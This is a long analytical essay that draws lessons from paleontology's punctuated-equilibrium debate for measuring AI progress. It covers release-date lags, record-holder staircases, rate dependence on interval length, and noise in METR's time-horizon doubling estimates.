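People easily confuse when an AI ability first exists, when someone measures it and when the public can use it. These dates may be months apart, and they need not come in that order. Users sometimes get a model before any outside evaluator has tested it.

*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The ability to find it therefore existed by May, but in a model that was not public and so did not appear in any series of released models. Like Darwin's barnacle from the Belgian chalk, the proof gives a latest possible date for when something arose but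 cannot show how quickly it did.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A graph of the best Anthropic model available on each day would show a sudden fall and, 19 days later, a sudden rise, though neither would reflect a change in what Anthropic could build. The models still existed in between, and any scores already recorded for them remained valid. At one doubling every four months, the underlying trend would have risen by about 11% over those 19 days, however large the rise on the graph.

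Even the date of public access can be vague. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so some people could use it before others. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials who tested a model 30 days early would record its abilities a month before customers could.

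If every model reaches the public six months after it first works, the public curve is the true curve shifted six months later, with the same slope. A change in the delay distorts the slope. Suppose ability inside a company doubles every four months, and over one year the company cuts its delay from six months to two. The public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve, a 16-fold gain where the true gain was 8-fold. The apparent doubling time falls from four months to three, although research has not sped up. If the delay instead grows from two months to six, the public sees only eight months of progress in the year and the apparent doubling time rises to six months, so a growing delay could hide a real acceleration.

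Which date to use depends on the question. To tell whether AI is speeding up a company's research, we need to know when its staff first had the model, because they can use it long before the public does. For effects on the wider economy, the date of public access matters more. For warning time, the relevant date is when someone who can respond learns of the ability. If that person had just under eleven months to act, a measurement that arrived three months late would leave fewer than eight.

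Forecasters cannot tell from release dates alone whether research sped up or companies shortened the delay between training a model and releasing it. They also need to know when each model finished training or first passed a given test. Companies have those dates, and outside evaluators can sometimes supply them, as when METR gets access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

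## Species, model generations and record holders as units of measurement

Paleontologists usually track a species over time, while AI forecasters may track one company's models, one type of model, or the frontier (the best performance reached so far by any system they count). The choice of unit determines which observations belong to the same series, and it can introduce a jump into that series before anyone calculates a rate.

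### Naming species by their form

Biologists can study whether living populations interbreed, but paleontologists have to tell fossil species apart by their form. Hohmann and colleagues point out that paleontologists typically recognise a new species by a sudden change in a trait. This is a problem for the claim that most change happens at speciation.

Suppose a lineage of snails never splits. Its shells stay about 20 millimetres wide for two million years, widen to 26 millimetres within 30,000 years, and then stay at that width. A collector names the wide shells as a new species. The collection now contains two species, with little change within either and a burst of change where one replaces the other. But the burst coincides with a new species only because the collector used it to decide where the old one ended. If a gap in the rock makes gradual change look sudden, a collector may also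 name the shells above the gap as a new species, and the false jump then enters the literature as a speciation event.

Two fossil studies found similar histories but classified them differently. Reyment, in *Phenotypic evolution in a lineage of the Eocene ostracod Echinocythereis*, describes a small crustacean that changed little for a long time and then shrank by about 20% in roughly 30,000 years. The smaller animals have their own species name, and Reyment calls the change a speciation event, although it happened along a single lineage. Malmgren, Berggren and Lohmann, in *Evidence for punctuated gradualism in the Late Neogene Globorotalia tumida lineage*, also found long stasis and a relatively fast change, in the foraminifera whose rock MacLeod later re-dated. They declined to call it punctuated equilibrium because the lineage had not branched and the change took more than 1% of the time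 that the descendant form lasted.

Critics called this reasoning circular within a few years of the 1972 paper. The usual reply is to check whether the ancestor survived. If narrow and wide shells occur side by side in the layers above the first wide ones, the lineage probably split, unless the two forms are, for example, males and females of one species. Jeffrey Levinton, a prominent critic of punctuated equilibrium, made the ancestor's survival a requirement.

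It removes only part of the problem, though. Some species split without any visible change in their shells, and paleontologists give both branches the same name. A list of recognised splits therefore leaves out those with the least change, even if every ancestor on the list survived. A real split also doesn't show that the lineage changed more during the split than at other times, so researchers have to measure the change in both periods.

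### Four species or thirteen

The most famous attempt to measure both used bryozoans, tiny, mostly marine animals that live in colonies. In *Jeremy Jackson, Bryozoa, and the Punctuated Equilibrium Debate*, Cheetham (2014) recalls trying in the early 1980s to sort fossils of the genus *Metrarabdotos* from the Dominican Republic. He had more than a dozen distinct forms but was convinced that they belonged to at most four species, so he classed most of them as intermediates. Then Jackson, a marine biologist, asked whether they might all be species. The forms differed clearly when Cheetham compared more than 40 traits at once, and with some misgivings he accepted a statistical cutoff that divided them into 13 species. This reclassified variation within species as differences between species.

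In *Tempo of evolution in a Neogene bryozoan* (1986), Cheetham compared nine pairs of ancestor and descendant species. He doubted punctuated equilibrium at the time, and he designed his tests to make gradualism hard to reject. In all nine pairs, the rate of change within species did not differ significantly from zero, so it could not account for any of the difference between ancestor and descendant. In at least seven pairs, the ancestor lived on after the descendant appeared. Gould later called the case "the most brilliantly persuasive, and most meticulously documented, example ever presented".

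Jackson challenged Cheetham to show that species defined by their skeletons were real species. Too few species of *Metrarabdotos* are still alive to test this, so they turned to three other genera living off Panama. They raised 450 offspring of known mothers in a common environment, and the skeletal analysis assigned all but nine to the mother's species. They also studied enzymes, whose forms depend on genes, in another 402 colonies, and could tell apart every pair of species they compared within a genus.

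Levinton accepted the match between skeletons and genes but objected that these species were only distant relatives. Their skeletons differed by averages of 41 to 77, depending on the genus, on a measure that averaged 26 in *Metrarabdotos*, so they were easier to tell apart. Jackson and Cheetham went back to one genus, *Stylopoma*, with more specimens from more places, and their new analysis split three Panamanian species into five. The average difference between species was now 6.6, and skeletal and genetic differences rose together, with a correlation of 0.74. But in one of the newly separated pairs, the skeletons differed by 5.8 while the genetic distance was only 0.004, where zero means identical gene frequencies, so the enzyme data gave almost no support for that split. The experiments are good evidence that species defined by bryozoan skeletons are usually real, but the finest divisions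 still depend on where the analyst puts the cutoff.

### The best example, reanalysed

In 2020 Kjetil Lysne Voje and colleagues reanalysed the part of the *Metrarabdotos* data that they considered suitable, covering seven species. They found "no evidence for punctuated evolution", according to *The most popular textbook example of punctuated evolution debunked* (2020), a University of Oslo press release. Rates of evolution, the strength of selection and the direction of change were no different at splits than within lineages. Random drift could have produced all the observed change. Cheetham's result had depended on how he handled missing data and on combining continuous measurements, such as width, with traits that change in whole steps, such as the number of teeth at the opening. It is unclear how to put these two kinds of trait on a common scale.

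The press release's "debunked" overstates the evidence. Seven species on one family tree give at most six splits, so the reanalysis could easily miss a real difference in rates. It removes the best example of change at speciation but does not show that speciation makes no difference. Stanley's *Why the punctuational model of evolution is valid* (2025) still presents the *Metrarabdotos* tree as wholly punctuational and does not cite Voje's paper.

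Tallies of published cases conflict because their compilers disagree about which cases qualify. Cheetham describes a 1995 tally in which Douglas Erwin and Robert Anstey classed 32 of 58 cases as gradual, with or without stasis, and 26 as punctuated. In 1999 Jackson and Cheetham applied stricter standards for dating, sampling and identifying species. More than half of the 58 cases failed on dating alone. Among bottom-living sea invertebrates of the last 25 million years, 29 of the 31 species they accepted showed punctuated change when lineages split. Jackson and Cheetham both firmly supported punctuated equilibrium by then.

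Gene Hunt designed the study in *Testing the link between phenotypic evolution and speciation* (2013) to avoid the circularity. He used 51 populations from 14 lineages of *Poseidonamicus*, a genus of deep-sea ostracodes. He described each shell by the positions of ten landmarks, most of which were largely unrelated to the features that specialists use to define the species. He then fitted a model in which shell shape jumps when a species originates and afterwards either wanders at random or fluctuates around an average. The version with fluctuation fitted better, and he used it to estimate how much of a species' total change happened at the split.

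The share of change that came at splits depended on the trait. It was nearly all for the main pattern of variation in shell shape, almost none for the second most important pattern, and about half for body size. Only the first estimate was at all precise, and the ranges for the other two ran from near zero to almost 100%. A researcher who had measured only the main pattern would have reported strong support for punctuated equilibrium, even though that pattern accounted for only a quarter of the variation in shape. Hunt wrote in a conference abstract, *Testing Punctuated Equilibrium in the Ostracode Genus Poseidonamicus*, that the theory's two claims "are not on equal empirical footing".

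### Bursts at branches that nobody has found

Researchers can also start from a family tree and ask whether bursts at its branching points help to explain the differences between species. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, write the change along a branch as

d = μτr + s

where μ is the average rate of gradual change, τ is the length of the branch in time, r lets the rate vary between branches, and s is the change that comes in bursts at branching points. They compared this model with one in which s is zero.

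The paper estimates that 99% of the change in 153 traits of squids, octopuses and their relatives, across 27 living and 52 fossil species, came at branching points. Each split altered about seven traits on average, while gradual change would have altered fewer than two in 500 million years. The share was 27% for a group of enzymes and 24% for the Indo-European languages. Among 11 standard sets of genetic data, there was evidence for bursts in five, evidence against them in three and no clear result in three. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Octopus, squid study yields new evidence on evolution* nevertheless quotes a comment that the paper "removes all doubt".

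Many of the branching points are inferred, because extinct or undiscovered species leave hidden splits along the branches of the tree. The model estimates the number of hidden splits from rates of splitting, extinction and sampling. It estimated about 111 in the squid and octopus tree, with a range of 60 to 163, and each can add its own burst. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that this went wrong for the nautilus. The model assigned a large total of bursts to its lineage, even though the living animal looks like its fossil ancestor near the root of the tree.

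The method never picked the wrong model in the main tests on simulated data, but every simulated history followed one of the two models. Neither model allowed for a burst of change without a split, like the one in Malmgren's foraminifera. The 99% is therefore better evidence that the change was uneven than that it happened when species split.

Stanley's indirect tests have a similar weakness. Nine families of mammals arose during the three million years of the middle Eocene, but species in these families lasted 3.5 million years on average. He concludes that change within species was far too slow to produce a new family, so a series of speciation events must have done it. The comparison does show that some lineages changed much faster than usual, but they could have done so without splitting.

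His other test uses "living fossils", which belong to groups with few known species over a very long time. Punctuated equilibrium predicts that groups that rarely split will change little, and these groups did change little. But this test is circular too, because paleontologists name few species from fossils that look alike. A group that hardly changed will therefore seem to have split rarely, however often it really did.

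*Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, a review, reports growing support for bursts of evolutionary change when species split. Such bursts probably do occur, but nobody knows whether they account for most of evolution or a small part of it, because so few studies measure change both within and between species on one tree.

### Why the best score so far is a staircase

AI forecasters often plot only the record-holding models, which lets them avoid deciding which models belong together. The resulting curve is always a staircase, whatever the underlying process, because the record stays flat until a new model beats it.

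Suppose people make n attempts at a task, each independent of the others, and nobody learns anything. The scores all come from one fixed distribution. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best so far, so the nth attempt sets a record with probability 1/n. The first attempt always counts as a record. The expected number of records is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

| Attempts | Expected records |
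|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 |

The best of 100 attempts is as likely to fall in the first 50 as in the last 50, so there is an even chance that the second half passes without a record. In that case, the curve would show a burst of early progress followed by a long plateau, even though the people making the attempts never got better or worse. These odds hold for any distribution in which ties are negligible. The number of records also stays the same on any scale that preserves the ranking.

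### Records in 6.8 million attempts

Real inventors do learn from each other. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines how much this changes the pattern, using more than 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, programming contests and Formula 1 lap times. The AI data cover 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms, about 27 per task. Those algorithms make up only 0.15% of the solutions, while 85% come from contests on the data-science site Kaggle.

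They found the same three regularities in every field:

- Waits between records vary enormously. Records tend to come in clusters, and most attempts fall in a few long stretches without one.
- Records accumulate faster than ln n but more slowly than n. People do better than independent luck, but each attempt does not have a constant chance of success.
- The longer a task has gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tends to be. Tasks in the same field therefore end up with very different numbers of records.

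Differences between tasks could explain part of the third regularity. Suppose records come at random, on average every 10 attempts for easy tasks and every 100 for hard ones. A long run of attempts without a record then suggests that the task is hard and that its next record is also far off, even though such runs don't change any task's chance of a record.

Yin and Wang explain all three with a simple model. A solution has many components, each with its own score, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. Some attempts are radical resets, which draw new random scores for every component. The others are small refinements, which redraw the score of one component of the best solution so far and keep the rest. After a success, refinement moves on to another component. If people have already tried k versions of a component, the next try improves it with a probability of about 1/(k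 + 1). Success is therefore likely just after a record, when people have tried few versions of the new component, and unlikely after a long run of failures.

In this model, the number of records after n attempts grows roughly as n/ln n. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of records by 50. It would multiply it by 1.9 if each result were independent luck, and by 100 if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record.

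A cluster of records need not be the aftermath of a breakthrough. Yin and Wang call the interplay between resets and refinements the key driver of progress, but their derivation gives the same main predictions for any share of refinements above zero, including 100%. The model produces bursts and plateaus even if nobody ever makes a radical innovation, so one cannot infer from that pattern that a radical innovation took place. The three regularities also concern when records fall, not how large they are, so they leave open whether any record was a discontinuity.

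### Attempts are not years

Yin and Wang's horizontal axis counts attempts, so to convert attempts into takeoff dates, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts people make each year.

If records again depend on independent luck and there are 100 attempts a year, the first year brings about 5.2 records, the second 0.7 and the tenth 0.1, so progress seems to stop. If the total number of attempts doubles every year instead, each year brings about 0.7 records indefinitely, even though nobody has learned anything. Under the n/ln n rule, going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 multiplies the number of records by 1.8, so with yearly doublings the records come at an increasing rate. The same relation between attempts and records can therefore look like stagnation, steady progress or acceleration when plotted against time.

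Unpublished attempts are another problem. A Kaggle contest logs every submission, but Yin and Wang's AI data come from Papers with Code, which tracked results mainly from published research. Researchers have more reason to publish a method that beats the record than one that falls short. If many failures are missing, records will seem more frequent per attempt than they were.

Access to the best solution also affects how often records are set. Some programming contests let everyone see the leading entries, while others hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed ones over the same interval. In closed data-science contests, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Yin and Wang suggest that AI companies that keep their best models private may gain a similar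 advantage. If so, a change in what companies disclose could alter the pace of records even if nobody's ability had changed.

### When the record changes hands

The frontier follows whichever system is ahead, so it can pass from one company to another. In this invented example, company A gains four points with every release and company B gains nine:

| Release | Company A | Company B | Frontier | Gain in frontier |
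|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 104 | 99 | 104 | 4 |
| 3 | 108 | 108 | 108 | 4 |
| 4 | 112 | 117 | 117 | 9 |
| 5 | 116 | 126 | 126 | 9 |

The frontier's pace more than doubles after the third release, but neither company has sped up. A frontier made up of several steady lines can accelerate but never slow down, because a line that overtakes another must be rising faster. The best available system really does improve faster after the third release, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that a company's research had sped up.

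A smooth line through Gould's Bermuda snails would have been misleading in the same way. Forecasters can guard against this by plotting each company's models separately, alongside the frontier.

### Labels that come after the scores

The common claim that AI makes large gains between generations and small ones within them is circular if the size of the gain determines what counts as a generation. This can happen because a company can test a model before naming it. Suppose a company's upgrades bring five points on average, with many small gains and a few large ones (an exponential distribution). If it reserves new whole version numbers for gains of more than eight points, about a fifth of its models will start a new generation. Those models will gain 13 points on average and the rest about three, even though every upgrade came from the same process.

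A useful definition of a generation has to be based on something other than the scores, just as Hunt took his landmarks mostly from features that did not define his species. An analyst could count a new generation whenever a company trains a model from scratch instead of training an existing one further, and then compare the gains from each. A large difference would be informative because the definition does not guarantee it. A surviving ancestor species shows that a lineage split, but an older model still on sale proves little, because a company can keep selling it however it made the new one.

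"Reasoning model" is a better label in this respect because it describes how a model works, and a model can work that way and still score badly. For some months developers also released reasoning and non-reasoning models side by side, so the two can be compared. Trend fits that separate the two groups give different slopes.

Analysts could instead have divided models by size, developer, training data or the use of outside tools. If they try 20 irrelevant labels, each with an independent 5% chance of seeming to mark a change of pace, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The case for "reasoning model" is stronger because developers presented the method as new when they released the first such models, before anyone could see what would happen to the trend. But some later models can answer with or without written reasoning, depending on a setting. Analysts should decide how to classify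 these models before seeing their scores, because deciding afterwards could let them widen or narrow the gap between the groups.

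## Why rates depend on the length of time measured

Even when researchers agree on a scale and on which observations belong together, the rate they calculate depends on how far apart in time those observations are. The paleontologist Philip Gingerich showed how large this effect can be in *Rates of evolution* (1983). He compiled 521 rates of change in body form, all expressed in darwins and measured over intervals from a year and a half to 350 million years.

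| Source | Rates | Typical interval | Typical rate (darwins) | Implied change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection experiments | 8 | 3.7 years | 58,700 | 24% |
| Recent colonisations of new places | 104 | 170 years | 370 | 6% |
| Mammals since the last ice age | 46 | 8,200 years | 3.7 | 3% |
| Fossil animals | 363 | 3.8 million years | 0.08 | 36% |

The intervals and rates are geometric means, and multiplying them gives the change in the last column. From the first row to the last, the interval grows about a million-fold and the rate falls about 730,000-fold, so the amount of change hardly differs. Fossil lineages followed for nearly four million years had typically changed only a little more than laboratory animals bred for less than four years. Gingerich concluded that nobody should compare rates measured over different intervals without first correcting for interval length.

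In a 1984 comment titled *Smooth curve of evolutionary rate: a psychological and mathematical artifact*, Gould objected that researchers notice and report changes of moderate size. Dividing a moderate change by a short time gives a high rate, and dividing it by a long time gives a low one. The corners of Gingerich's graph for low rates over short times and high rates over long times therefore have to be empty. A lineage evolving at 0.08 darwins for 3.7 years would change in size by 0.00003%, which nobody could detect. One evolving at 58,700 darwins for a million years would multiply its size by a number with more than 25,000 digits.

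Gingerich had himself called the relationship an artefact of comparing a narrow range of change over a wide range of times. In his reply, he still argued that rates need adjusting for their time intervals, whatever the cause. Gould's point about selective reporting is strongest for a collection like this one, drawn from many separate studies, and weaker for a single fossil series. In 1993 Gingerich proposed calculating the rate between every pair of samples in one series and plotting those rates against the intervals. The slope of such a plot can help show how the lineage evolved.

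### Trends, random walks and errors

Suppose a trait changes by a steady m units a year, plus a random yearly step of typical size s. Researchers measure it twice, t years apart, with a typical error of e each time, and divide the difference by t.

The trend contributes mt to the difference, so it contributes m to the rate however long they wait. The random steps partly cancel. Because they are independent, their variances add up to s²t, which makes the typical net change s√t and its contribution to the rate s/√t. The two measurement errors contribute a variance of 2e² whether the samples are a year or a million years apart, so their contribution to the rate is √2 × e/t. Altogether,

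average squared rate = m² + s²/t + 2e²/t²

If the interval becomes 100 times as long, the measured rate stays the same for a pure trend, falls to a tenth for a pure random walk and falls to a hundredth for pure measurement error. The rate therefore varies as t to the power 0, −1/2 or −1, respectively, where t is the length of the interval. Between the first and last rows of Gingerich's table, the power is about −0.98.

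This matters for punctuated equilibrium because a burst is, by definition, short. If a speciation event takes 50,000 years and the species lasts five million, the rate of change in a random walk will typically be ten times as high over the event as over the species' whole existence. If the measured changes were only measurement error, the ratio would be a hundred. A high rate over a short interval and a low one over a long interval are therefore weak evidence of a burst, unless the researcher also knows how fast the lineage changed over other intervals of 50,000 years.

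David Sheets and Charles Mitchell pursued the mathematical part of Gould's objection in *Uncorrelated change produces the apparent dependence of evolutionary rate on interval* (2001). If the amount of change is unrelated to the length of the interval, dividing by the interval is enough to produce Gingerich's pattern. Luke Harmon and colleagues' review, *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (2021), extends the pattern beyond body size to changes in DNA and the rates at which species arise and die out. In each case, the highest rates come from the shortest intervals. They group the statistical explanations into estimation errors and models that misdescribe the process.

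In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (2024), Brian O'Meara and Jeremy Beaulieu argue that measurement error makes evolution look faster over short intervals. When they shuffled the measured changes at random among the time intervals, the resulting curves were practically the same as the real ones, which shows how little the curves reveal about evolution. But the shuffle alone can't show that the changes are measurement error. A lineage in stasis has real fluctuations that are about as large after a thousand years as after a million, so shuffling them would also leave the curve intact. To distinguish real fluctuations from measurement error, researchers need an independent estimate of the error, for instance from the number and spread of the specimens in each sample.

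### From seven months to 3.6

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That would mean progress is almost twice as fast, but METR changed both the period and the tasks between the two estimates, and each change affects the measured doubling time.

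In January 2026 METR (2026) published estimates that let us separate the two effects. It had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and it calculated doubling times over several periods with each suite (confidence intervals in brackets, where METR gave them):

| Models released since | Original tasks | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | about 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
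| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

On the original tasks, measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 raises the pace from 1.9 doublings a year to 3.4. Switching to the enlarged suite raises it to 4.1. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, or 3.3 doublings a year. That looks like a slowdown of about a fifth compared with the 89 days from January, but a large acceleration compared with the seven months from March 2025.

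The enlarged suite did not change the long trend, partly because METR could not rerun the oldest models and kept their earlier estimates. Among the models it did rerun, the new tasks widened the gap between old and new. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The gap between these two models, released 32 months apart, grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so follow a slightly different trend. It had good reason to remove tasks that were confusing or easy to cheat on, but the later doubling times still measure something a little different.

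The software that runs the tests can also affect the measured horizon. METR tested five models on the original tasks with both its old software and its new software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The ratio between the two horizons roughly doubled, although the models and tasks were the same. Some of this change was due to chance, since models don't give the same answers every time, and METR found very little difference when it repeated the comparison with three models on the enlarged suite.

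Estimates over short periods can also be inconsistent, even when analysts use similar data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated in August 2025 that horizons had doubled about every 185 days during 2024 and every 135 days during 2025. METR's later fit to all models since 2024 on the original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days, shorter than the estimate for either year. Later releases may explain some of the difference. Gains between the last model of one year and the first of the next may also contribute, because they count in the combined trend but not in a separate trend for either year.

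The newest models are the hardest to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the suite had too few hard tasks. Enlarging the suite had already lowered the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimated times. METR also left some notable releases unmeasured, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These gaps matter little to a trend since 2019 but could easily change one that covers half a year.

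Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, on which public models reached up to 27 hours. Combining this figure with METR's estimate of twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, would give little more than one doubling in about nine months, far slower than the trend METR reports. That rate would be misleading because the two measurements used different tasks.

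Even with perfect measurements, the time horizon may not have a single doubling time, because of the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in early 2023, and the best model two years later had one of about an hour. Three of those roughly four doublings lie in the easy stretch, so a trend fitted to those two years could predict the next two poorly.

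### Two months apart and two years apart

To see how much the length of the period matters, suppose horizons really double three times a year and each model's estimate has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. That error is realistic, because METR says the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, in both directions. A 95% range of one doubling either way implies a standard error of about 0.5.

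If the errors are independent, the difference between two models has a standard error of √2 × 0.5, or 0.71 doublings. Dividing by the time between them gives the standard error of the pace:

| Time between models | Expected gain (doublings) | Standard error of the pace (doublings a year) | Chance that the pace seems at least twice the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.5 | 4.2 | 24% |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2% |
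| 1 year | 3 | 0.71 | under 0.01% |
| 2 years | 6 | 0.35 | under 0.01% |

Comparing two models released two months apart could plausibly give a rate anywhere from five halvings to eleven doublings a year. The newer model also has a 24% chance of seeming no better than the older one, which many people would take for a plateau. For models released two years apart, the plausible range is 2.3 to 3.7 doublings a year.

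Measuring more models within a short period doesn't reduce the standard error much. Four models spread evenly over six months reduce it only from 1.4 to about 1.3, while thirteen models spread over two years reduce it to 0.22. If companies keep releasing models at the same rate, doubling the period cuts the error by a factor of nearly three, because the slope is then estimated from more models over a wider range of dates.

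The assumption of independent errors is probably too pessimistic for neighbouring models. They attempt the same tasks, so if the suite suits AI unusually well, both horizons will be too high and much of the error will cancel out. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.75, the standard error for models two months apart would halve, to 2.1 doublings a year. That is still too large to distinguish three doublings a year from five.

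### When noise makes progress look faster

METR's table and Gingerich's both show higher rates over shorter periods, but noise doesn't explain both in the same way. Gingerich ignored the direction of change, so a shell that shrank by 10% counted the same as one that grew by 10%. If researchers measure an unchanging shell twice, they will almost always find some difference, and without minus signs these differences can't cancel out. The average rate therefore rises as the interval gets shorter.

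AI forecasters normally keep the minus signs on negative rates. If they compared many pairs of models two months apart, as in the example above, the average would be close to the true pace of three doublings a year, because the pairs that came out far too fast would offset those that came out far too slow. If they dropped the signs, the average would be 4.2 doublings a year. If there were no true progress, the average would be zero with the signs and 3.4 without them. Measuring over a short period therefore makes an AI trend less certain, but not steeper on average.

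Selective reporting can make rates depend even more steeply on the length of time measured. Suppose an analyst looks at ten separate pairs of models, with the models in each pair released two months apart, and writes about the fastest pair. With the same errors as before, that pair will show about 9.5 doublings a year on average, more than three times the true pace. This can happen unintentionally, because surprising releases attract more attention than releases that land on the trend. People who expect AI to stall can make the opposite mistake by picking the slowest pair.

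Choosing the start of a trend after looking at the graph has the same effect. An analyst who tries every date and keeps the one followed by the steepest slope will usually find some acceleration, even in a steady trend with noise. Formal tests for a breakpoint, the date at which a fitted trend changes slope, have to allow for this search. The choice of 2024 is easier to defend than most, because METR had already raised the possibility that progress sped up in 2024 when it published its first graph in March 2025. Models released after that provide a fairer test, and they did continue to improve faster than the old seven-month trend. Their improvement is stronger evidence of an acceleration than the 109-day and 89-day estimates, which also include the models that prompted the suspicion.

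### Errors that leave the slope alone

Some large errors hardly affect a trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 to see what happens if the human times are wrong. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from only a few people and usually leaves out those who failed.

Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

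An error that affects every human time equally shifts the whole graph, here by 1.2 doublings, without changing its slope. It does change the estimated date when horizons will reach a particular length. At 3.6 months per doubling, that date moves by a little over four months, a large part of the eleven months of warning in the earlier example.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more able people. If it did, an ordinary professional would need longer for the hard tasks than METR recorded, and the range of task lengths would be wider than it looks. If the people on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the one-minute tasks, the range would grow from 8.9 doublings to 9.9, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 3.2. Witkin had the opposite worry, that METR's testers were especially slow on long tasks. The reanalysis also did not cover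 the choice of tasks, which shortened METR's doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. It therefore found that doubling times are robust to errors in the human times, but we can't assume that they are robust to a new suite of tasks.

### Arguments from a few months of data

In spring 2026, several releases in quick succession made people wonder whether AI progress had begun to accelerate again. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 came less than three months after Opus 4.5 and that Claude Mythos followed two months later. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Mythos seemed to represent six months of progress in two, but outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's version.

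Todd called Mythos a single data point and said it was too early to tell, which seems right. If Anthropic's index had errors like those in the worked example, a steady trend would produce a gain at least this large about once in 13 comparisons. Several companies release models every few months, so such gains would appear fairly often. Todd also said the two months might be three, depending on which date counts as Mythos's release. That would reduce the apparent speed-up from threefold to twofold, whereas adding a month to a two-year period changes the pace by only 4%.

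Annualised rates can make growth over short periods look more dramatic than it is. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, because it tripled in that quarter and 3⁴ is 81. The annualised figure would have been 53 if revenue had grown by a factor of 2.7, and 119 if it had grown by a factor of 3.3. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep growing so fast, partly because there wasn't enough computing power.

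Early in 2026, one noisy estimate made a reasonable forecast by Cotra look badly wrong. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twelve hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. By November, METR's highest figure for public models was 27 hours, close to the original prediction. The new tasks are harder, so this doesn't prove that Cotra should have stuck to the forecast.

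Critics of fast timelines use short periods too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. Some of the argument concerns levels. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models. This gap of five doublings is much too large for the measurement errors discussed here to explain, though it could reflect the difference between METR's tidy tasks and the messier work inside a company.

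Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. At METR's pace, horizons should have grown by 1.1 doublings over those roughly four months. Even with that growth, errors of 0.5 doublings at each end would make measurements show no growth or a decline about 6% of the time. OpenAI's data may well be more precise, since staff give AI a great many tasks. But if staff hand over harder work as the models improve, the measured horizon will rise too slowly, however many tasks OpenAI counts. Measuring over a longer period won't correct this unless someone keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

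## Testing steady, stepped and accelerating models against the data

For much of the dispute over punctuated equilibrium, paleontologists decided by eye whether a series of fossils showed steady change, a burst or no change. In 1980 Cisne and colleagues reported a pulse of change in the number of rings along the tail of the trilobite *Flexicalymene*. Hunt points out that Levinton later cited the same series as an example of gradual change. Reviewers who counted such judgments also disagreed. Gould concluded that stasis and punctuation prevailed, while Gingerich and Levinton found little support for either.

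Arguments like this are hard to settle because it's unclear which measurements would count against "gradual" or "pulsed" change. Paleontologists made progress when they turned each explanation into a formula that gives a probability for any series of measurements. AI forecasters have begun to do something similar.

### The random walk as the default

The first statistical tests, from the late 1970s, used the random walk as the null hypothesis. A random walk of n steps, each of typical size s, typically produces a net change of about s√n. Much less change than that would suggest stasis, and much more would suggest a trend.

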